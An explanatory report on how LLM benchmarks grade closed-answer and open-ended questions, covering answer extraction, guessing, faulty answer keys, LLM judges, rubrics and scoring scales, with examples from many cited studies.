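# Open-ended and closed-answer questions in LLM benchmarks: how each is graded and what a combined score means

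## What makes a benchmark question open-ended or closed

Researchers compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by testing them. A benchmark is a repeatable test with a fixed set of questions, a procedure for putting them to a model, and a procedure for marking the answers. Some benchmarks mix two kinds of question. Closed questions, such as those in a multiple-choice exam, have a predetermined right answer. Open-ended questions call for an explanation, an analysis or an essay, which a person or another model has to read and judge. The people who run a mixed benchmark often add the marks from both kinds into a single total.

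An *item* is one question or task together with whatever a grader needs to mark it. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes its questions from the gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. Each item in its benchmark, GAOKAO-Bench, contains the question, the standard answer, the number of points it is worth and a worked analysis. The stored correct answer is the *answer key*. The *grader* turns the model's answer into a mark. It can be a few lines of code, a teacher, or a second language model, which researchers call an *LLM judge*.

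*Reliability* is how consistent a score would be across different graders, runs and samples of items. *Validity* is how well the score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A computer-marked spelling test is very reliable, but a publisher would learn very little from using it to choose novelists. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends deciding what to measure before looking for a benchmark that measures it.

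### "Objective" and "subjective" describe the marking

Many benchmark papers call closed questions "objective" and open-ended ones "subjective", terms that come from teaching. The University of Illinois' *Improving Your Test Questions*, a guide for lecturers, calls an item objective if students pick an answer from a list or supply a word or short phrase, and subjective if they organise and present an answer of their own. The University of Babylon's *Objective and Subjective Testing*, citing a 1989 book by Hughes, bases the distinction on scoring and calls a test objective if the examiner uses no judgement.

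Whether a question is open-ended or closed has little to do with whether its subject is factual. "Explain why the First World War began" is a question about facts, but an examiner has to use judgement to mark it. A machine can mark "Which of these four philosophers wrote the *Critique of Judgement*?", even though the book is about taste and beauty.

Recent papers on LLMs define open-ended and closed questions slightly differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) calls a task closed-ended if the model picks from a set of options and open-ended if it generates something new. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) classifies tasks by how the result is checked, so it counts programming problems as closed-form when automatic tests can check whether the program works. Under the first definition, the same problems are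 open-ended because the model writes the program from scratch. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) comes closer to classifying items by content. Its objective items have factual or widely known answers, while its subjective items need interpretation, advice or attention to the user's situation.

This report distinguishes closed-answer from open-ended questions by how they are graded, because a combined score is calculated from those grades. A *closed-answer question* has acceptable answers that its author fixed in advance, so grading it requires no judgement of quality. An *open-ended question* has many possible satisfactory answers, so a person or an automated judge has to assess the quality of each response.

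A question's subject matter does little to determine whether it is open-ended or closed. For example, Li and colleagues took 100 closed questions from Chinese civil service exams, in which candidates read a passage and choose its main idea from four options. They made the questions open-ended by having a model read the same passage and write the four options itself, one correct and three misleading. A judge model gives each option up to ten points for qualities such as fluency and how easily a reader might confuse it with the alternatives.

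Closed items still involve human judgement, but at an earlier stage. Carro and colleagues distinguish the *annotator*, who writes the right answer before any model sees the question, from the *evaluator*, who assesses a model's output. For a closed item, the annotator makes the difficult judgement once, and every model is graded against the same answer, even if it is wrong.

### From a fixed key to free judgement

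Between a letter on an answer sheet and an essay there is a lot of middle ground. One topic is enough to show it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LHMKE*, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions from primary school to professional certificates, include this medical item: when in the cardiac cycle does the first heart sound occur? The model chooses among four phases, and the key is A, the isovolumetric contraction period. A program compares one letter with another. (The three variations that follow are invented.)

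Without the options, the item becomes a short-answer question with "isovolumetric contraction" as its key. A model might write "isovolumic contraction", which means the same thing, or "just as the ventricles begin to squeeze", which a cardiologist would probably accept. A program that checks for an exact match rejects both. The item is still closed, because the key determines what is correct and the grader only has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to show an LLM the key and have it return only "correct" or "incorrect". On items with whole-number answers, the LLM's verdicts matched those of fixed rules in 99.31% of the runs where the rules could find a final answer. Phrases from physiology leave more room for dispute than numbers do.

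A benchmark question might ask the model to explain what produces the first heart sound. The question's author can give the grader a *reference answer*, a sample correct answer to use as a guide: pressure in the ventricles rises above pressure in the atria, the mitral and tricuspid valves shut, and the closure sets up vibrations. Good answers will differ in wording, order and detail, and some answers will get the valves right but the pressures wrong. The question is open-ended because the grader has to award part of the marks for partly correct answers.

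The grader's freedom depends on the *rubric*, the written list of criteria or scoring points. A yes/no criterion such as "Names both valves" leaves much less room for judgement than a 1-to-10 score for "Quality of explanation". *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes/no criteria because people can label them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs extra design and more subjective calibration. Recent benchmarks of professional work divide the judgement into many small checkpoints, though someone still has to choose and weight them. The rubrics in *Xpertbench* (2026) have 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research that keeps the label "subjective task", typically spreads 100 points over 12 to 16 sub-dimensions in a rubric.

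The last example is an essay on what a doctor can still learn by listening to a heart, now that portable ultrasound exists. Two excellent essays could reach opposite conclusions, so a reference answer would not help much. Without one, the grader has only general criteria and a sense of what good writing on the subject looks like. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) uses eight benchmarks, chosen to vary in how far an answer can be verified and how much discretion the grader has. They include two collections of mathematics problems with definite answers, MATH-500 and AIME, and two sets of chatbot requests, Arena-Hard and WildBench, for which judges rate helpfulness, relevance and overall quality.

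Specialists in educational testing described a similar range long before LLMs. *Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items* (Bennett, Ward and colleagues, 1990) orders items from multiple choice to live performance by how tightly each constrains the answer. *Computer-Based Assessment in E-Learning* (Scalise and Gifford, 2006) describes 28 item types in seven steps, from fully selected to fully constructed answers. Tighter constraints on the answer usually leave the grader less freedom, but a grader can also have no freedom when the answer is fully constructed, as when automatic tests decide the mark for a computer program.

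### Where accuracy, relevance and coherence come in

Accuracy matters for all benchmark questions, from closed to open-ended, but the word's meaning changes. For closed questions, it usually means the share that a model got right. For an open-ended question, it means how correct a single answer is. In *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), graders gave one star to a completely wrong answer, two to a partly correct one and three to a completely correct one.

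*Relevance*, how far an answer addresses the question, matters mainly when the model chooses what to say instead of picking a letter. Not every rubric lists it separately. LLMEval's published criteria don't include relevance, but its graders still mark it, by giving off-topic replies the lowest mark for informativeness.

*Coherence*, how well the parts of an answer fit together and follow logically, affects the score when the grader reads the reasoning as well as the result. GAOKAO-Bench has both objective and subjective questions, and models write out their reasoning for both. Only the final answer earns points on objective questions, while teachers also consider the reasoning on subjective ones. A lucky guess after muddled reasoning therefore earns full marks on a closed question but probably loses some on an open-ended one.

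In LLMEval-2, the second LLMEval dataset, an item that Zhang and colleagues call objective can have a closed answer and an open-ended explanation. Graders give objective answers up to 5 points, based on whether the answer and its explanation are correct, and they have to read the explanation to judge it. They give subjective answers up to 14 points for accuracy, fluency, informativeness and logic.

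### How four mixed benchmarks divide their items

The fourth benchmark in the table, from *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), contains open-ended questions in Chinese across ten categories, such as role-playing, calculation and safety. Half are single questions and half add a follow-up.

| Benchmark | Closed ("objective") items | Open-ended ("subjective") items | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
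| GAOKAO-Bench | 1,781 | 1,030 | University entrance exams, 2010–2022 |
| LHMKE | 7,884 | 2,581 | School, postgraduate entrance and professional exams |
| LLMEval-2 | About 25–30 per subject | About 10–15 per subject | Students in 12 subjects; 480 items in all |
| SuperCLUE | A four-choice version of each single-turn open item | 600 (300 single-turn, 300 multi-turn) | Modelled on real users' queries |

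The counts are not fully comparable, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the GAOKAO-Bench questions by "whether they require human scoring". They classed 218 cloze (fill-in-the-blank) items and 26 correction items as subjective, but a fill-in-the-blank item would count as objective under the Illinois guide. If a blank has only one acceptable answer, the item is closed even when a teacher marks it, because the teacher is only checking for a match. Human marking may still have been sensible in 2023, since one mathematical value can be written in several ways. But the two types make up 24% of the subjective items, and only the other 786 are labelled "open-ended question". A model's subjective score on GAOKAO-Bench therefore reflects its ability to fill in blanks as well as its free writing.

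The mix of question types can also vary within a benchmark. A quarter of LHMKE's items are subjective, but the share is 43% in the school exams, 21% at college level and under 10% in the professional exams. A comparison of a model's school and professional results is therefore partly a comparison of different question mixes. The overall split in LLMEval-2 is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues write in one place that each subject has equal numbers of both kinds, but in another give the unequal figures shown in the table.

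### Why designers mix the two

The most obvious reason to include closed questions is that they take less work to grade. GAOKAO-Bench scored twelve models on its objective questions by automatic matching. It reported scores for five models on its 1,030 subjective questions, with two teachers marking each answer. That comes to 10,300 marks, and a sixth model would have added 2,060.

LLM judges have since made open-ended marking much cheaper, so cost is a weaker reason to use closed questions than it was in 2023. Some human work remains, because the International Network advises evaluators to check such judges against human marks on a representative sample. Repeatability has held up better as a reason, since a program that compares an answer with a key gives the same answer the same mark every time, whereas an LLM judge may not. Even with closed questions, though, the model under test can answer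 the same question differently on two occasions.

One argument for open-ended questions is that they resemble what people ask chatbots. Xu and colleagues point out that users mostly ask open questions, and they drew their ten categories from queries on a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Bennett similarly argued that, for human examinees, tasks that require producing an answer generally reflect study and work more faithfully than multiple choice does. Liu and colleagues add that a multiple-choice question requires only a simple judgement, which a model may reach by a shortcut.

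That last complaint is fair for multiple choice but too harsh for closed items in general. A competition mathematics problem with a single number as its answer can be very hard, and a model is unlikely to get it right by guessing. A stronger objection is that, as Li and colleagues note, closed-form benchmarks measure only whether the final answer is correct. A user who wants a clear explanation or a tactful letter needs more than that. The International Network also warns that a decision to automate marking can gradually push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily, and away from the ones they set out to measure.

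Another reason to mix open-ended and closed questions is to match a human exam that does. Zhang and colleagues kept both kinds, which let them convert a model's results to the gaokao's own 750-point scale, but they also kept the exam-setters' compromises. The Center for Assessment's *Item Type Considerations* (2018), a brief on American state tests, notes that extended tasks very rarely appear in end-of-year exams because they take too long and cost too much. Exams limit open-ended questions partly for the sake of the people who sit and mark them, and a benchmark that copies the proportions keeps those limits even when a machine does both the answering and the marking.

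## How closed-answer questions are marked

Before a program can compare a model's answer with the key, it has to find the answer in the model's output. A model asked for one number may write several paragraphs first, revise its answer partway, and state the result in wording the program wasn't written to handle. Any of these can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

### From the prompt to the mark

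Suppose a benchmark asks for the perimeter of one of the two triangles formed by cutting a square with 7-inch sides along its diagonal. Two sides of the triangle are 7 inches long and the third is 7√2 inches, so the correct answer is 14 + 7√2. The question is invented, but the answer is a real one from Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models, ran a ranking of them called the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tests included 1,324 hard mathematics problems.

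The first stage is the prompt, which contains the question and usually instructions on format. The leaderboard's prompt included five worked examples, and every reply had to end with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct."

A sensible reply can be marked wrong because the question is faulty. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) checked the 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, and found 61 that came with an image in the original contest. Most of those images were missing from the dataset. One problem with a missing image asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown". OpenAI's GPT-5 pointed out that there was no figure and asked for it, but the automatic grader marked this reply wrong because the expected answer was 23.

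Next, the model writes its reply, and it may reach a length limit before it finishes. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, gives a model up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model that reaches the limit before submitting an answer scores zero, even if it had already worked out the answer.

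A program then searches the reply for the final answer, a step called extraction. One model on the Open LLM Leaderboard finished with "Therefore, the perimeter of one of these triangles is 14 + 7√2 inches". The program marked this reply wrong because it lacked the set phrase the program was searching for. FrontierMath avoids this problem by having the model submit a short computer program that returns the answer.

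Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as units, spacing, capital letters and British or American spelling. The leaderboard used SymPy, a software library for algebra, to put each answer into a standard form. It couldn't handle "100%", and it reduced the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, to 0. In the triangle example, a program might delete "inches" but read "in" as two variables multiplied together.

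The program then compares the two answers. A model might give the perimeter as 23.8995, which is right to four decimal places, but the leaderboard made no allowance for rounding and treated even 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. How lenient to be is partly a choice. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes a prompt that OpenAI wrote for checking whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. Under this prompt, "72 degrees" matches "72", but 649 does not match 3245/5. According to the prompt, the two are equal, but the grader may make only trivial simplifications.

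The last stage is the mark, usually 1 or 0. A correct reply that passes every earlier stage still gets a 0 if the answer key is wrong.

Failures like these had a large effect on the leaderboard. When Hugging Face replaced its marking program with a better one, Math-Verify, and re-marked all 3,751 models, they gained an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The gains were very uneven. Scores for the DeepSeek family almost tripled, because those models usually put their final answer in a typeset box that the old program couldn't read. The leaderboard presented its scores as a measure of mathematical ability, and for that purpose the old ones were badly wrong, although one could argue that a model should lose marks if it doesn't follow the required format after being shown five examples.

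Multiple choice is easier to mark because the program only needs to find a letter. Artificial Analysis asks for a last line such as "Answer: A" and searches for that first. If the search fails, it tries eight looser patterns, and it always takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. One of the looser patterns looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, which as written would wrongly take the "p" from "the answer is probably C".

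In 2023 there was no standard way to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for marking MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. The first checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, even if some other word was more probable. The second had the model write the letter. The third compared the probabilities of the full text of each option. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8% respectively. It scored higher than Falcon-40B under the first two methods and lower under the third. Hugging Face later switched to a version of the third program that matched MMLU's original method.

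### Exact match and partial credit

The strictest rule is exact match, which marks a reply correct only if it is identical to the key after normalisation. It works well for letters and whole numbers. For names, a designer can store several acceptable answers. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether personal details about the user affect a model's factual accuracy, marked TriviaQA's quiz questions by exact match against such lists.

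Questions with several correct answers also need a rule for scoring partly correct responses. For example, if a question has five options and A, C and D are correct, all-or-nothing marking gives credit only for selecting exactly those three. One form of partial credit counts how many of the five options the model correctly selected or left out. Another subtracts the number of wrong selections from the number of right ones and divides by three, the number of correct options.

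| Options the model ticks | All-or-nothing | Share of options classified correctly | Right ticks minus wrong ticks, divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The second rule gives 0.4 to a model that ticks nothing and an average of 0.5 to one that flips a coin for each option. Under all-or-nothing marking, the coin-flipping model succeeds on average once in 32 attempts. All-or-nothing marking therefore rarely rewards guessing, but it can't distinguish a near miss from complete ignorance.

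Benchmarks that mark by automatic tests also differ in whether they give partial credit. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 computing tasks, a model passes a task only if it passes every test. For AutomationBench, which tests office work across several apps, Artificial Analysis gives a model the percentage of objectives it completed, or zero if it did something forbidden.

### What guessing adds

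Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among *m* options for the rest. It gets all of the known questions right and one in *m* of the others, so its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 70% on average with four options per question (0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7), and 64% with ten. The formula *k* = (*ms* − 1)/(*m* − 1) estimates the share of answers known, *k*, from the score *s* and the number of options *m*. For a score of 0.7 with four options, it gives 0.6.

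Guessing also narrows the gaps between models' scores. A second model that knows 70% of the answers would score 77.5% on the four-option test, so a ten-point lead in knowledge becomes a 7.5-point lead in score. One remedy is to deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer on a four-option test, so that blind guesses score zero on average. For AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions without answer options, Artificial Analysis reports a net score that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

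The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, which is often false. A model that knows 60% of the answers, and on the rest can rule out two of the four options and guess between the other two, scores 80%. If the questions include tempting wrong options, a model may do worse than chance on the ones it doesn't know.

The options can also give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and where chance is 10%. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this makes them easier to tell apart from the right one.

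41% is not a suitable replacement for 1/*m* in the formula, because Chandak and colleagues trained the model specifically to exploit these clues. Without that training, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that sees the question may not use the clues at all. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a guess among ten options has only a 10% chance of being right.

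Chandak and colleagues note that the order of the options can also matter. Suppose a model answers A whenever it is unsure. The formula still holds if A is correct for a quarter of those questions, but if A is correct for 40% of them, a model with *k* = 0.6 scores 76% instead of 70% (these figures are invented). An evaluator can check for this by asking each question several times with the options in different orders.

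### When a model compares the answer with the key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. About 24% are multiple choice, according to Scale AI, which helped create it, and the rest need a short answer. Exact match works badly for these short answers, which can be chemical names, formulas or sets. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's HLE page lists one answer key as {{1,4},{2},{3, 5}}, with a space after only the last comma. A program that compared characters would reject the same answer if it were spaced consistently.

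HLE uses a language model to compare each answer with the key. The model under test must give an explanation, a final answer and a confidence percentage. The grader receives the question, the whole reply and the key. Its instructions, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, are to copy out the final answer, say whether it differs meaningfully from the key, and reply "yes" if it matches or "no" if it doesn't. The grader may allow a small margin of error on numbers, but must reply "no" if there is any ambiguity. It is also told not to try to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key.

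Marking a closed answer is a much narrower task than judging an essay's quality. The grader uses the explanation only to find the final answer, and it doesn't have to check whether the answer key is correct.

SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, also uses a model to match answers. One question asks where Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer in the study of biological rhythms, went to medical school. Akpinar and colleagues marked SimpleQA answers with the dataset's own grading prompt. For multiple-choice questions, they used a model only to extract the chosen letter and a program to compare it with the correct one. The AA-Omniscience grader marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial answer or not attempted. The last verdict distinguishes declining to answer from making up an answer.

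Comparing two answers can still be difficult. One Omni-MATH answer key is a sum whose *i*th term is the smaller of *n* + 1 − *i* and 2*i* − 1. GPT-5 answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two expressions are equal (for *n* = 3, both give 4), but this is not obvious. Omni-Judge, the grading model released with the benchmark, rejected the answer because only one of the expressions involved rounding up. GPT-5 mini, a newer model also used as a grader, accepted it.

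Ballon and colleagues used Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini to mark five models on 4,181 problems they had cleaned up. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements, excluded those where the dataset was at fault, and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases. The sample contains only disagreements, so this isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. Its mistakes affected the ranking, since Gemini 3 Pro moved up to first place when GPT-5 mini did the marking. For one model, the two graders' scores on the hardest problems differed by 12 points.

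GPT-5's total, however, hardly depended on the grader. Omni-Judge must therefore have made mistakes in both directions that roughly cancelled out, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the individual marks are right.

### When the key is wrong

A grader that follows its instructions perfectly will reproduce every error in the key. In the same sample of 100 disagreements, Ballon and colleagues found 11 wrong or incomplete keys. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs but leaves out 9 and 2, which also work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general and complete answer, and GPT-5 mini, following the key, marked it wrong.

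Several audits in 2026 found that wrong answer keys are common in difficult benchmarks. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest, *HLE-Verified*, and had experts check all 2,500 HLE questions with help from language models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the wording of the question or the worked solution, not the key.

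One HLE question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast "draft" model proposes words and a slower model accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of the proposals the slower model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer key said "less than 1", on the grounds that computer chips introduce rounding differences. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that applied the algorithm correctly and answered 1 was marked wrong.

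The corrections raised scores substantially. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 48.2%. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%. All seven models in their results table scored higher after the corrections, but their order stayed the same, apart from a tie that the corrections broke.

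These gains may be overstated. Zhai and colleagues used language models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. The researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested.

HLE's creators have since published their own cleaned-up version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis switched from the original to HLE-Diamond in October 2026. The company had found similar problems in its own test of reading long documents, and corrected 16 of 100 answer keys when it revised that test.

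Questions written by experts can have these errors too. Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI doesn't say how many of these had wrong keys rather than other faults.

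It takes less work to check the answer key only for questions that almost every model gets "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, compared models' answers with the keys for 73 multiple-choice questions and reviewed by hand every question where at most one model's answer matched the key. The review found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. This method misses a wrong key that matches a common mistake, because several models will then be marked correct.

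### Matching free answers to the key

One way to keep models from using clues in the options or guessing among them is to remove the options. In the method Chandak and colleagues call *answer matching*, the model under test sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as the key. HLE already graded its short-answer questions this way. Chandak and colleagues added a systematic comparison with multiple choice and with graders that don't see the key.

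They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two graders each mark half of the answers correct and agree on 90% of all answers, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so π is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The first test used competition problems from the MATH dataset, where fixed rules can determine whether a free-form answer is right. Chandak and colleagues took answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each method's results with those from the rules.

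| Method | Agreement with the rules (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, does the same | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without the key | 0.72 |
| The tested model accepts or rejects each option separately, all-or-nothing | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the rules, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer unaided. The all-or-nothing variant gave almost the same total as answer matching, about 50% against 52%, but its low π means that it often gave credit for different questions.

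In the second test, people marked four models' free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that made sense without the answer options and had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that compared answers with the answer key agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Models that graded without the key agreed less well, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

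The human graders also compared each answer with the key, since few people could have solved such a range of questions themselves. The second test therefore measures how well a model does the same matching job as a person, and would not reveal a wrong key. It also favors methods that use the key. The comparison with multiple choice is also a little unfair because choosing from a list is a different task from producing an answer. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures how well a model does at multiple choice, but they object that people mostly use models to produce answers.

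Removing the answer options from the selected GPQA-Diamond questions lowered scores by more than 20 points and changed how some models ranked. Without the options, the best of the models tested in 2025 got about 60%. This format cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

These results are probably better than Omni-Judge's poor ones because models have improved at matching answers and because olympiad answers are harder to match than most. Chandak and colleagues say that older models were not good enough at matching.

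Answer matching has practical limits. More than half of the original questions failed the selection, often because it was unclear without the options what kind of answer was wanted. Science and mathematics questions passed more often than others. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague reply or several answers at once. For tasks such as translation or summarising, no list of stored answers could cover all the good ones.

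## How open-ended answers are marked

Take the earlier open-ended question about what produces the first heart sound. Its reference answer covers the rise in ventricular pressure, the closing of the mitral and tricuspid valves, and the resulting vibrations. Suppose a model gives this reply (the reply and the marks for it below are invented):

> The first heart sound marks the start of ventricular contraction. As the ventricles squeeze, the pressure inside them rises above that in the atria. This forces the aortic and pulmonary valves shut, and the sudden closure causes the vibrations that a doctor hears through a stethoscope.

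The reply is clear and to the point, but it names the wrong valves. The aortic and pulmonary valves shut later in the heartbeat and produce the second sound. The model could lose a quarter of the marks or all of them for this mistake, depending on how the benchmark's designers set up the grading.

### The grader and what it sees

A cardiologist would notice the anatomical mistake at once. A paid annotator without medical training probably wouldn't, since nothing in the reply looks suspicious. A strong LLM judge should catch it, but a weak one might miss it because the reply is so well written.

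Some benchmarks use more than one kind of grader. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write 80 tasks, list the criteria for a good answer to each, and mark replies from three models. The researchers then compared dozens of LLM judges with the experts and chose one to mark every later model.

The information a grader is given limits what it can judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a coherence prompt that shows the judge only the answer, so the judge can tell whether the sentences fit together but not whether they address the question. ProfBench's judge is given the answer and one criterion but not the task, so each criterion has to make sense by itself. For example, a criterion would need to say "States that the mitral and tricuspid valves close" rather than "Names the right valves". *The Hitchhiker's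 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving the judge a reference answer for factual tasks where its own knowledge may be unreliable. A weak judge would be much more likely to notice that a reply names the wrong valves if it had a reference answer to compare.

### What coherence and relevance mean in judge prompts

Many researchers take their definition of coherence from G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring summaries with a language model. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reprints this definition, under which coherence is "the collective quality of all sentences" and a summary should not be "just a heap of related information". *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) uses a similar definition and separates coherence from fluency, the quality of individual sentences.

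*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a study of long answers, judges relevance by whether the answer "directly addresses the given question". *OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits relevance into how well the answer responds to the main intent of the question and how much redundant material it adds. Under this second definition, padding lowers the relevance mark even if every sentence is on topic.

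Some grading prompts combine separate qualities in one score. In *Model vs. User* (2026), the coherence score also covers grammar and vocabulary, and its lowest band includes replies that are "completely off-topic". A logical answer to the wrong question could therefore get a low coherence score.

A judge can assess coherence and relevance without checking a single fact, which is how the heart reply could earn full marks for each.

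People comparing long answers may overlook errors in the same way. Jahan and colleagues scored pairs of answers on nine qualities and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), while factuality had a weight of only 0.05 and relevance had a negative weight (−0.31). These numbers are rough because automatic tools produced the quality scores and some of the qualities overlap. In addition, about 70% of the sampled pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where preference was measured by the difference in users' votes. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a grader's general impression to judge accuracy.

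### Scales and their written anchors

A score from 1 to 5 means little without descriptions of what the numbers stand for, called *anchors*. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, marks the coherence of literary texts from 0 to 2. A text with obvious logical contradictions gets 0, and one with at most two logical flaws gets 1. *Model vs. User* divides a 100-point scale into five bands and describes each one. The coherence prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* describes only the two ends of its 0-to-5 scale, so each judge has to decide what the numbers in between mean.

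A finer grading scale isn't necessarily more informative. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people and models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and people and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale.

The coarsest way to mark an answer is with a yes/no verdict on each criterion. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such verdicts with 0-to-10 ratings. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but with the stronger of two judges they were less accurate in all four settings tested. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three larger models, not with people. The researchers also tested whether a judge should write its critique before or after its verdict. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, which is a little surprising, since many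 prompts ask for the reasoning first. Both judges were fairly small models, and the researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique may lead it to a wrong verdict.

### Five methods and three different marks

The simplest method is to give each answer one overall score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a sample prompt in which the judge gives a single number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". The heart reply is clear but partly inaccurate, and the prompt has no rule for weighing clarity against accuracy, so a judge could defend a 4 or an 8.

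Scoring each criterion separately shows the trade-off between criteria, but it is vulnerable to the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one quality affects the marks for the others. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge consider one criterion at a time. It cites research on the effect in human graders from as early as 1920.

A judge can mark an answer against a checklist of points that a good answer to that question should contain, instead of rating its general qualities. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, writes a checklist for each question and fixes it before marking starts. Each point earns 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between different LLM judges' marks rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when checklists replaced general qualities. *OpenBioRQ* had not yet compared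 the marks with human experts', so the judges may have agreed on the wrong marks.

The usual rule for turning checklist verdicts into a mark is a weighted share. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, use

mark = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *v* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and subtracts marks when the fault is present. The software raises any total below 0 to 0. A judge can also reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the designer decides whether to skip that criterion or count it as a failure.

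Comparing a response with a reference answer works well for the heart question, but a good response may lose marks because it takes a different approach.

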